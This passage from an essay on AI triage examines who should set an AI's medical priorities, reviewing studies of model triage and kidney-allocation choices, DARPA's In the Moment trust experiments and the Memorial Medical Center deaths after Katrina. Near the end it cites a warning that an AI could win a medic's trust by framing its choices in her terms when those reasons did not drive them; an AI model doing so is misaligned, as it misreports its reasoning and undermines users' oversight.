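Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that this is always a loss. Writing mainly about hiring, they point out that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. It doesn't reduce the number of helicopter seats either. They add that bias may be easier to detect when every outcome comes from one source, though this counts in favor of the default only if somebody looks for the bias. They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm wastes the information several independent judgments would provide. They also concede that a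 shared algorithm is sometimes more likely to shut out an entire group, for example when every available algorithm is known to have an extreme bias against some group.

### An unstated trade-off in emergency triage

Even a decision about one patient involves a value judgment about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated this judgment from medical skill by asking each model how likely a patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. If missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the best policy is to refer anyone whose probability of needing emergency care exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). That threshold is about 9% when *r* is 10, and 50% when *r* is 1. If two models with these thresholds both put a patient's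 probability at 30%, the first would refer the patient and the second would not.

The researchers inferred the value of *r* behind each model's decisions by comparing the model's estimates with its advice. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning on 1,248 versions of written cases. With no stated priority, *r* varied widely between models and shifted with the level of reasoning. A technician who reduces the reasoning level to get faster answers may therefore change the profile without knowing it.

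Yamin and colleagues began their project after other researchers found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognized only about 48% of clear emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other cases. Three newer or larger models that the team tested caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. The team then told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral. It caught about one and a half times as many emergencies as before, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

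Yamin and colleagues conclude that the service's implicit priorities caused much of the failure. Priorities are unlikely to explain all of it, because a lower threshold normally brings more false alarms as well. The researchers also found that the service did worse than it could have done with GPT-5-mini's probability estimates, perhaps because it applied no consistent trade-off. They could not investigate further because the service's instructions and configuration are undisclosed and the tested version is no longer available.

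A cautious default that suits ordinary emergencies could also be wrong after a bombing. Sending someone to hospital unnecessarily usually wastes time and money, but when ambulances are scarce, an unnecessary red tag can take one from someone who will die without it.

### Kidneys, blame and equal chances

Experiments on kidney allocation are closer to the choice over the helicopter seat, because two patients need one organ. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with human participants in earlier experiments. In 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, people picked the patient whom fewer participants favored 17% of the time. The models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. They also rarely chose to flip a coin when they had that option.

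Most models, like most people, favored younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed, but they diverged in how they weighed one consideration against another. In a comparison with 289 people, the participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of either patient's drinking habits or general health. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these preferences may have changed.

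*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) provides newer evidence on merit focus. It tested 12 models in 19 configurations on a choice between a patient with no harmful habits and one whose drinking, drug use or smoking may have contributed to kidney failure. The options were to choose either patient or leave the decision to chance.

| Who decided | Share choosing the patient with no harmful habits |
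|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Most models left the kidney allocation to chance. They rated patients about as responsible for harmful habits as people did, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5, but rated allocating a kidney on that basis as much less fair. Llama 4 Scout, however, almost always chose the patient with no harmful habits. An organization that chooses between these models is therefore also choosing a level of merit focus.

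The frequent random choices seem to contradict the rare coin flips in the earlier experiment. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their scenario, in which the patients differ only in habits that don't affect their medical outlook. Without that condition, a model might prefer the lighter drinker for medical reasons. Neither experiment shows how a model would treat an attacker, who has harmed other people.

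The human majority doesn't prove that blame *should* count, and Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus that it should. Ignoring blame may be more ethical, but the developer of a model that ignores it has still settled the question differently from most of the human participants.

Default priorities may also depend on who appears to be in charge. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about rare diseases. Every model favored justice over the other three values, usually as equal distribution rather than priority for the neediest. The models resembled one another much more than those in ValuePrism did, perhaps because the cases and measures differed. In the rare-disease dilemmas, the models' choices varied most with the decision-maker named in the case. For GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times higher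 when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. The committee cases also differed in content, so the decision-maker's label alone may not explain the gap. If it does, describing the user as a commander instead of a medic could change an AI's priorities.

### The developer as setting authority

If nobody sets an AI's profile, its developer holds two of the three powers involved in setting one: choosing which attributes count and giving them values. This is true even if the developer never chose any triage values, because authority over a default depends on control as well as intention. The developer can change the default and decides when to do so, while a hospital that has never measured the default may not know what it is. The default values may be a by-product of general training. Hosseini and colleagues think it plausible, for example, that training penalizes answers that look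 discriminatory and so encourages equal chances, though they doubt that this explains the whole pattern.

There is a serious case for leaving the default in place. A default gives similar patients similar treatment, and a developer can test it on thousands of cases before release, which a field hospital cannot do. Amateur adjustments can also do harm. In the TRIAGE experiments, telling models to follow utilitarian principles made three of the six less accurate, even though triage has a broadly utilitarian aim. Most models in ValuePrism also had priorities that would not be unusual in a physician.

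The first objection to leaving the profile to the developer is that it has no mandate. Patients did not choose the company, and it neither treats them nor answers for the military operation. Disclosure is also poor. Some developers publish principles, and Chandak and colleagues cite Anthropic's, which list autonomy, protection from harm and equal treatment as values for its models to weigh. But such a list doesn't settle how much each value should count when three people need one seat.

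Updates weaken the argument from testing, because test results apply only to the version tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available a year later under the same name and by the same route. Given identical prompts, it still favored graduates of elite universities, but about four-fifths as strongly. The notice that providers promised before changes ranged from none to six months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a larger shift in ChatGPT-5. Between tests run two months apart under the same model name, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed.

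A change of that size could decide who gets the helicopter seat. Suppose an update cut *m*, the penalty for blame in the earlier formula, by a fifth, from 0.06 to 0.048. The penalty would then be below the 0.05 needed to put the bystander ahead, and the attacker would get the seat.

An army can prevent updates from changing a model's default profile by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. But the developer would still have no mandate to set the profile. Someone with a right to set it would have to measure the default and decide whether to accept it. Accepting it would then be a way of setting the profile, and patients would know whom to ask for the reasons.

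## The individual clinician

If a developer has no mandate to set an AI's decision profile, the obvious alternative is the clinician who delegates the decision to it. The In the Moment program planned for this arrangement in its second phase. Viktoria Greanya, chief scientist of Parallax, says in Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* that everybody makes decisions differently and that the AI "should be able to align with the specific person who's delegating".

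The case for giving clinicians this authority is the argument from delegated agency. It has four premises:

- The clinician is answerable for the patients.
- A clinician at the scene notices things that rules miss.
- An AI that acts for someone should act as that person would.
- Clinicians will not use an AI that decides differently from them.

### Being answerable for patients

A medic who delegates triage to an AI may later have to explain to a family, a commander or a court why a casualty was left behind. It seems unfair to make her answer for choices based on someone else's priorities. If the army gives her an AI that favors its own soldiers, and she would never favor them herself, she can reasonably object to being blamed when a bystander dies as a result.

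Her objection supports a right to refuse the AI, or to have whoever set its profile take responsibility, but not a right to set the profile herself. People who are answerable have to answer to somebody, usually by a standard they did not write. A surgeon can answer for an operation because others can compare it with accepted practice. If she could also choose the standard, she would have little left to answer for. A medic who says he put a man last because the man deserved it has explained his decision, but he hasn't shown that he had any right to make it on those grounds.

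### Judgment at the scene

Triage tags don't always match how urgently patients need care. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, a review of research on START, includes a study of a real train crash with 265 victims. The START tags agreed poorly with the outcomes the researchers had specified for each color, and many victims got a more urgent tag than they needed. A clinician who can see that one red-tagged patient is stable and another is getting worse has a good reason to depart from the tags.

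However, a profile recorded weeks earlier contains a medic's priorities but not what she would notice on the day. Suppose the attacker turns out to be a fourteen-year-old boy who was forced to take part. The medic might stop blaming him once she learned this, while an AI that has him listed as the attacker would keep applying the same penalty. Judgment at the scene is therefore a reason to let clinicians override the AI, and it counts against delegation in the strict sense, whoever set the profile.

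The person at the scene may also be a poor model. Wiggins (2026), writing on military ethics, says triage requires judgment calls by people who "may be undertrained in the task". An AI matched to such a person would copy priorities that the person has had little chance to develop. In DARPA's example, novices rely on an AI modeled on experts, which would avoid this problem.

### Acting as the clinician would

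Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for AI that reasons as its user would with enough time and information. In their example, a hospital requires a physician to let an AI decide which dying patient gets a kidney. One possible system decides as she would when calm and rested, while another makes similar decisions by a method she understands but finds foreign. They argue that many people would prefer the first system, especially when the stakes are high, and that researchers should develop reliable ways to build it. Such a system would also have to report its reasoning truthfully, because its user can't otherwise tell whether it reasons as she does or only reaches similar decisions.

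A survey of 150 people in the United States tested demand for three kinds of AI, which participants had to assume were equally accurate. The first could not explain its decisions. The second explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way. The third explained them accurately and mirrored "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem". Of the participants, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the third kind. A statistically significant majority chose it in five of 16 uses, which included medical allocation and military targeting. In questions about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, more than a quarter rated it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter rated this very desirable.

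The participants were members of the public, not medics. Because they had to assume equal accuracy, their answers don't show how much accuracy they would give up for familiar reasoning. The "thoughtful, informed person" also need not be the participant, so choosing that system is different from asking for an AI with one's own values. Later questions described systems that reasoned as the participant would, but the alternatives matched the participant's decisions equally well. No option was an AI that followed a publicly agreed rule. The kidney questions also put participants in the place of a hospital administrator, not a patient on the waiting list.

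The survey is therefore evidence of what people want from an AI that acts for them. It can't establish that they are entitled to it when the AI's choices affect somebody else. Keswani and colleagues claim only that some people and organizations may trust no other kind of AI to stand in for them when the stakes are high. One of their examples also shows why the premise needs a limit. A person who manages a family's savings would want a tool that applies her investment philosophy together with "the family's risk assessment approach". A medic likewise acts on behalf of her patients, and an AI that acts for her takes on her duties to them. The AI should do as she would only where she has the right to act that way, and whether she may rank patients by blame or by unit is the point in dispute.

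### Whether medics would endorse their own answers

The premise also assumes that a measured profile captures what the medic would want. Probes record what people choose, which may differ from what they believe is right. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who says he values educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. Similarly, a medic could believe that unit membership is irrelevant and still favor comrades on the probes. An AI matched to her answers would automate a bias she would rather correct. The researchers suggest showing users such conflicts and asking them whether to change the model or the decision.

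People also answer the same question differently on different days. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which 30 and 82 participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, participants almost always repeated their choice. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Their answers changed 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the patients differed in several conflicting ways.

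Triage probes resemble the controversial cases because their designers look for choices on which reasonable people differ. If a medic departed from her usual answer 15% of the time, she would do so on about two probes in a set of twelve. That is a sizable error when those twelve answers are the only measure of an attribute.

The reasons people change their minds also matter. Some participants in the larger study relied on fewer patient characteristics in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. An AI should ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow those that come from clearer values, but a record of choices doesn't show which kind occurred. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about their reasons. Four changed their opinions during the conversation,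 and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. All of these participants were laypeople, and trained medics may be more consistent.

### What clinicians would refuse to use

The program has run several experiments on whether medics trust an AI more when it shares their priorities. Medics' attitudes toward human colleagues suggest that they don't need an exact match. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Borders and colleagues (2025), in which medics said they would delegate to others who took more or less personal risk than they did, provided the difference stayed within an acceptable professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favored his own group. A single shared profile that excluded such favoritism could satisfy these medics without matching any one medic's priorities exactly.

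Personal risk is also the attribute that an individual medic has the strongest claim to set, since her own life is at stake. But the claim has limits, because a more cautious medic may leave some casualties waiting longer.

Clinicians may have reason to prefer a profile they did not choose. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, Umlauf, Remley and colleagues expect casualties in a major war to force medics into complex, repetitive triage decisions. They hope AI support can reduce moral injury, the lasting distress of doing or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. An AI that copies a medic's priorities may give her less relief than a shared rule, because she would know that her own values had determined who waited.

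Medics gain bargaining power by refusing to use the AI. An army that needs them to use it has a practical reason to accommodate them, but refusing to use an AI unless it favors his unit doesn't give a medic a right to that preference.

### Two medics and one AI

The main objection to matching the AI to each clinician is that it treats equal patients unequally. Suppose two medics share one AI, which loads the profile of whoever is on duty. The day medic's profile subtracts 0.08 for blame and ignores unit membership. The night medic's profile ignores blame and adds 0.24 for unit membership. The table shows the results of the earlier formula for the three casualties competing for the helicopter seat.

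| Profile | Soldier | Attacker | Bystander | Who gets the seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day medic | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | Bystander |
| Night medic | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Soldier |
| Average of the two | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 | Attacker |

The bystander has a 60% chance of survival if the attack happens during the day and a 15% chance if it happens at night, even though her injuries and the helicopter are the same. The only difference is who is on duty, and that should not affect her chance of survival.

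The AI can't match both medics if they are on duty together. If it averages their profiles, it sends the attacker, whom neither would have chosen.

### How much triage raters disagree

Real clinicians disagree a good deal when they rate the same patients. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is the share of ratings that agree and *pₑ* is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly. If two raters agree on 60% of patients and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.2.

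For *Single-rater reliability of a three-dimensional instrument for decision-making in tertiary triage* (2023), Bushuven, Bentele and colleagues sent 16 written intensive-care cases to 80 physicians in five German hospitals, and 29 completed the survey. Agreement between physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.25 for the patient's chance of survival, 0.31 for the prospect of regaining the ability to make decisions, and 0.33 for length of stay. Kappa fell to 0.13 when the researchers added these ratings into one priority score. Three of the cases appeared twice, and kappa between a physician's first and second ratings of survival was only 0.50 to 0.57. The researchers concluded that more than one person should make such decisions.

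Ambulance triage shows a similar spread. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* tested a version of the South African Triage Scale on 30 written cases. The raters all agreed on three cases and used all four urgency levels for nine others. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.60, and 0.62 without the raters' discretionary upgrades, so most of the disagreement arose before they used that discretion.

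These studies measured all disagreement, including mistakes and uncertainty about a patient's prospects, and better medical predictions would remove some of it. Differences in values probably account for part of the rest. One of the German cases was a pharmacist with advanced motor neuron disease who wanted to live so he could finish his writing. Some physicians rated his prospects for autonomy as poor even though he would still have been able to make his own decisions, so they may have been judging whether his life was worth prolonging.

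### Variation by accident and by design

A defender of individual matching can reply that a patient's fate already depends on who is on duty. *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* (Smulowitz, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) linked 421,301 emergency visits by Medicare patients in Massachusetts to surveys of 889 clinicians. Clinicians who were less tolerant of risk tended to admit more patients. The study was observational, but it suggests that personal disposition affects ordinary care on a large scale. On this view, an AI that copies the night medic leaves the bystander no worse off than the medic would.

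Software changes the moral position, however, because it makes the variation deliberate and easy to avoid. Without the AI, nobody may know that the night medic favors his own unit, and his habits would be hard to change. Somebody has to measure and store his preference and set the AI to load it every evening, so the army knows before any attack that bystanders will do worse at night. It could end the difference by using one profile for both shifts, so it must justify to bystanders any decision to keep two.

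Some human variation is avoidable too. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, agreement on which patients should have priority for intensive care was 0.61 with a shared algorithm and 0.51 when physicians relied on their own judgment. Matching an AI to each physician would give up this modest improvement. *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients*, a Canadian survey, also warns that differences in practice during pandemics and other times of severe shortage can create mistrust between patients and those who treat them.

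The defender might answer that a single profile creates the monoculture described earlier, while different medics at least give everyone some chance. If some variety is desirable, the army could build a lottery into the shared profile and publish the odds. That would be better than relying on the duty roster, which would make the attacker's chance depend on how many medics on the staff happen to disregard blame. Nobody would have chosen those odds or told him what they were.

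### Memorial Medical Center

Leaving priorities to clinicians is hardest to defend in the case of Memorial Medical Center, a New Orleans hospital that floodwater cut off after Hurricane Katrina in August 2005. Fink (2009), a journalist with a medical degree, reconstructed the events from records and interviews with dozens of people.

The hospital's 246-page emergency plan gave no guidance for a complete power failure or for evacuation through flooded streets. On August 30, Richard Deichmann, the head of the medical department, proposed that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders leave last, and other doctors agreed. Such an order means only that staff should not revive a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped. Deichmann told Fink that he took it as a sign of a terminal or irreversible condition, and so thought these patients had the "least to lose". LifeCare, a separate company with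 52 patients on the seventh floor, had no part in the discussion.

The backup generators failed early the next morning. Staff then sorted more than a hundred remaining patients into three groups. People who could sit up or walk went first, and the very ill and anyone with a do-not-resuscitate order went last. No doctor was officially in charge of the sorting. Anna Pou, a cancer surgeon, did much of it with the help of nurses. She followed no particular protocol and had little if any training in triage.

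The rule applied to people its reasoning did not fit. Vera LeBlanc, who was 82 and recovering from surgery, had a do-not-resuscitate order that was more than a decade old. Doctors told her family that she could not leave, but her son and several others carried her to a boat anyway. She smiled and chatted as they carried her. Another patient's daughter tried to cancel her mother's order and says staff told her that no doctor was available to do it. Her mother was among the patients who died on the seventh floor.

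Some of what happened on September 1, as helicopters and boats emptied the hospital, is disputed. Mortuary workers later removed 45 bodies, and a laboratory found morphine, the sedative midazolam or both in more than half of the 41 it analyzed. Fink concluded that at least 17 patients had received injections of these drugs. One doctor, John Thiele, told her that when he injected patients "the goal was death". Another, Ewing Cook, said he had used morphine on August 31 to hasten an unconscious patient's death, partly to free her nurses for other work. Pou acknowledged giving patients medication but insisted she did so only to relieve pain, according to HeraldNet's *Doctor not charged in deaths at New Orleans hospital*. A LifeCare nurse told investigators that Pou had spoken of "lethal doses", which Pou's lawyer denied.

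State agents arrested Pou and two nurses in July 2006 on accusations of second-degree murder. Several outside experts judged most or all of the nine deaths on the seventh floor to be homicides. Another thought it impossible to determine the cause because the bodies had lain in the heat for ten days. JURIST's *Grand jury refuses to indict doctor in Hurricane Katrina hospital deaths* (2007) reported that prosecutors dropped the charges against the nurses after compelling them to testify. In July 2007 the grand jury declined to indict Pou on any count. In Publishers Weekly's *Triage Tragedy* (2013), Fink describes a juror who felt that a crime had occurred but that there wasn't enough evidence. The allegation that Pou murdered patients remains unproved.

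The order in which patients were evacuated bears most directly on who should set a decision profile, regardless of what anyone injected. Experienced clinicians moved patients back in line because of do-not-resuscitate orders, which were written for another purpose. In the clinicians' defense, the official plan was useless and somebody had to decide. The case is as much an argument for writing rules in advance as a criticism of the people who had none.

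Pou later helped write and pass three Louisiana laws that protect health workers from most civil lawsuits over their work in disasters, except for willful misconduct. Such laws may encourage clinicians to stay and help. They also weaken the claim that clinicians should set the priorities because they will have to answer for them.

An AI that decided as these doctors would when calm and rested might have avoided errors that came from exhaustion, but it would not have removed their disagreements. Years later, Cook told Fink that he still did not feel bad about what he had done, and Thiele maintained that he had acted rightly. Bryant King, an internist in the same building, had objected at the time that hastening deaths was not a doctor's job. He had also canceled Cook's order to turn off a patient's heart monitor, and Cook had told the nurse to reinstate the order. If each doctor had delegated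 to an AI that followed his considered views, a patient's care would still have depended on which doctor was responsible for him.

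## Whether medics trust an AI that shares their priorities

The last premise of the argument from delegated agency is that clinicians will not use an AI that decides differently from them. The In the Moment program has tested a version of this claim by asking whether people trust an AI more when its priorities match their own.

### Trust, delegation and trustworthiness

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Delegation goes further. A medic who follows advice still makes the decision herself, whereas delegation transfers authority and gives up some control, as *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) explains. She might trust an AI but refuse to delegate because she thinks a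 person should make the choice, or delegate to an AI she distrusts because forty casualties are waiting.

An AI is trustworthy if it deserves trust, but a medic can trust one that estimates survival badly or distrust one that estimates it well. DARPA (2024) acknowledged this difference when it described its goal as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The program's experiments mostly measure whether people are willing to trust the AI. Cohn and colleagues measure trustworthiness itself by the alignment score, which records how closely an AI's choices match a particular person's. By that definition, if the night medic favors their own unit and the day medic does not, the same AI favoring that unit would be trustworthy on the night shift and untrustworthy on the day shift.

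### The first experiments

Cohn and colleagues first checked with ten people that triage priorities differ measurably. They then tested how those priorities relate to trust with 32 participants, who included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. The participants worked through triage scenarios in text and in virtual reality, and the researchers used their responses to profile each person on value of life and quality of life. The participants then read the decisions of anonymous decision-makers, rated how much they trusted each one and said whether they would delegate to it. The decisions came from AI systems tuned to 14 to 16 different targets.

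Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The team attributed this to the small number of probes, AI systems trained on too narrow a range of situations, and scenarios too unclear for participants to apply their priorities with confidence. These explanations are plausible, but the effect may also have been small or absent. With 32 independent pairs of scores, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. Several ratings from each participant make a test more sensitive, but an experiment of this size could still miss a weak effect.

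For the next study, the team cut each scenario to six probes and added an estimate of each casualty's injury severity, based on vital signs. Participants also saw the options the AI had rejected. This time, alignment on value of life predicted trust and willingness to delegate, while the results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. Because the team changed several things at once, the study can't show which change mattered. The severity estimates may have made it easier to tell whether a decision-maker was trying to save the most lives, without revealing much about how well patients would function afterwards.

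### What rescoring can show

Cohn and colleagues then rescored the same answers with their calibration method, which infers a person's profile from how a reference group answered. After rescoring, alignment on quality of life also predicted trust and delegation.

Such a result can show that poor measurement may have hidden a real relationship. Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them, roughly according to the formula

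observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. Suppose the true correlation between alignment and trust is 0.40, and the trust ratings have a reliability of 0.8. If the alignment scores have a reliability of 0.3, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.20. A better scoring method that raised the reliability to 0.7 would increase this to about 0.30, which could be enough to make the result significant without any change in what the participants did.

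Rescoring can't show that the relationship would appear again in new data, because each new scoring method is another opportunity for a significant result to arise by chance. With five independent attempts, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Different scorings of the same answers are not independent, so the real risk would be lower, and Cohn and colleagues describe only one replacement method. A convincing test would still require choosing the scoring method before recruiting new participants.

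### Agreement among people without training

Smith and colleagues ran a pilot study for the program with 263 civilians who had no medical or triage training. Each participant made choices in four triage scenarios, then saw a decision-maker make either the same kind of choice or the opposite in four similar scenarios. Some participants saw an explanation with each decision, some could open one by pressing a button, and some got none.

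Among those with the button, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker had agreed with the participant. Agreement and trust were weakly correlated, at 0.22 for the 45 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 0.15 for the 218 recruited through Reddit.

The evidence that explanations increase trust is weaker than Smith and colleagues suggest in their discussion. Trust was lowest without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also conclude that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the decision, but in their regression, the lack of an explanation lowered trust more among participants who disagreed. That difference was not significant either.

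### Sixty-four military medical personnel

The program's evaluation team provides the strongest evidence from the intended users. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. The team measured each person's attributes, then selected the AI targets closest to and furthest from that person's profile. Participants then rated their trust in an aligned AI, a misaligned AI, and a baseline AI with no target.

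Alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. In both cases, alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. If both scores were normally distributed, the more aligned of two random medic-AI pairs would also have the higher trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The result for delegation looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline AI, they chose the aligned one in 85% of cases. This is compatible with the weaker result for trust. Some people give higher ratings than others, which adds noise to the trust scores but doesn't affect a forced choice, because each person compares the two AIs directly. A forced choice also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

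Medics had to pick one of the two AIs, so a medic who would rather have decided for herself still counted as preferring one of them. The 85% therefore doesn't measure the share of decisions that medics would hand over. Kitware reports a separate DARPA goal of raising the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% in the program's first phase to 85%.

The correlation may also overstate how much alignment would matter in practice. The researchers gave each person the closest and the furthest available targets, which created a wider spread of alignment than medics would encounter if an army chose among several reasonable profiles. Wider spreads tend to produce larger correlations. The design is still a sensible way to test whether an effect exists.

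McVay and colleagues also checked whether the written probes predict what people do in a less restricted virtual-reality scene. They report that a person's attributes predicted the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and tagging, among other behavior, but they don't give the size of these effects. This supports the claim that the probes measure something real about how medics act, but it is not a further test of trust.

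Two peer-reviewed publications from 2025 address the same question. Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025) presented *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* at an engineering conference in May. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October, and its title matches the evaluation team's conclusion. Because this research comes from one program, it may draw on overlapping data, so these publications should not count as independent replications.

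### The British trials

The trials of October 2025 could show whether the findings hold in another country's forces. According to Dstl, they took place at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Researchers measured the participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the participant's, and the participant decided whether to trust the simulated medic enough to delegate.

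Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no results. The trade publication Pathfinder International mentions early findings that closer alignment could increase confidence in delegating, but gives no figures. The full results would be especially useful for quality of life, one of the attributes in the trials. If the researchers fixed their scoring method beforehand, they could test the relationship that Cohn and colleagues found only after rescoring.

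### What the participants were judging

Neither Cohn and colleagues nor Dstl told participants that they were judging an AI, and the British medics learned this only after the exercise. Concealing it let the researchers separate the effect of shared priorities from whatever people already think about AI. But medics in the field will know that they are delegating to software, which could change how much they delegate.

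In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) asked 132 participants, most of them recruited from a university, to choose 13 of 20 patients for a clinic to treat. Participants could then keep their own selection or accept that of a collaborator, which Lee described to them as either human or automated. Nobody delegated to a collaborator with different goals. When goals matched, participants delegated more often to a human than to an automated collaborator. The task was far from battlefield triage, since each patient came with points for profit as well as for severity.

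*Who is more trustworthy?* found a similar preference among users of medical triage services, who trusted a human triage doctor more than an AI one. The gap narrowed when the AI seemed more human. Smith and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, people preferred humans for life-and-death decisions, while in another they were more willing to delegate to an AI because they thought it less likely to pursue its own interests. The effect of telling trained medics the truth is therefore hard to predict, and the blinded experiments can't show it.

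The choices were also simulated, so a participant who delegated to the wrong decision-maker did not watch anyone die or have to explain the decision to a family. DARPA's program page, *In the Moment*, describes research on whether people will delegate to the algorithms in an immersive testbed. Virtual reality can reproduce noise and time pressure better than a written question can, but participants still aren't responsible for a real patient.

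No experiment measured patient outcomes. The trust ratings show only what participants thought of a set of decisions. People can be expected to approve of decisions they would have made themselves, whether or not those decisions are good for the casualties. Dane Morey, a researcher quoted in Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, argues that the joint capability of people and machines is what matters in such settings. A fair test of a triage AI would therefore count how many casualties survive when medics work with it, including when they decline to use it.

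### Right choices for the wrong reasons

An alignment score based on choices doesn't show whether an AI made them for the medic's reasons. Suppose a medic gives a helicopter seat to a bystander because the bystander has the lowest chance of survival without it. An AI that gives lower priority to patients who are to blame for the incident might also choose the bystander. After several such choices, the medic could conclude that the AI shares her priorities. But if an attacker were the worst off in the next incident, she would send the attacker and the AI would not.

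Park and colleagues separated agreement about decisions from agreement about reasons. They measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain with a questionnaire. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisors answered each dilemma, and participants picked the advisor they would want to ask.

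| Advisor's recommendation | Advisor's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The option the participant's values favored | The participant's own value | 31% |
| The option the participant's values favored | The competing value | 29% |
| The opposite option | The participant's own value | 40% |

The most popular advisor disagreed with participants about what to do but appealed to what they cared about. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative. When participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, their preference shifted away from this advisor and toward the one that agreed with them about both what to do and what mattered, although none of the three had a statistically significant lead.

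Participants rejected all three advisors more often when the AI would do more on its own. They did so in 12% of cases when they would only consult the advisor, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain the rise from 12% to 38%. Many people did not want an AI to act for them even though one of the three advisors always matched their values in both its recommendations and its reasons.

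The study's participants were members of the public with everyday problems, and medics with too many casualties have a stronger reason to delegate. The study still points to an option that military participants lacked when choosing between an aligned AI and a baseline AI. It also suggests that trust experiments should show participants an AI's reasons as well as its decisions, whereas Cohn and colleagues showed only the decisions.

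Adding explanations would create another risk. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations tailored to how a user decides can steer the user, especially when they are inaccurate but plausible. An AI could win a medic's trust by describing its choice in her terms, even if those terms had nothing to do with the choice.

### From trust to authority

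If medics do delegate more to an AI that shares their priorities, as the main finding suggests, that justifies letting them set the profile only if the profile they are most willing to delegate to is also the best one. The case of the night medic, who favors his own unit, shows that the two can differ. He would have every reason to trust an AI with exactly his priorities, but it would save fewer people than an AI that followed survival gain alone.

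A medic who favors his own unit's wounded might trust an AI less if it ignored unit membership. An experiment would attribute his distrust to poor alignment, even though the casualties as a group would do better with that AI. His trust depends on whether the AI agrees with him, which a bystander has no reason to care about. In war, favoring one's own wounded also raises a legal problem that trust cannot remove.

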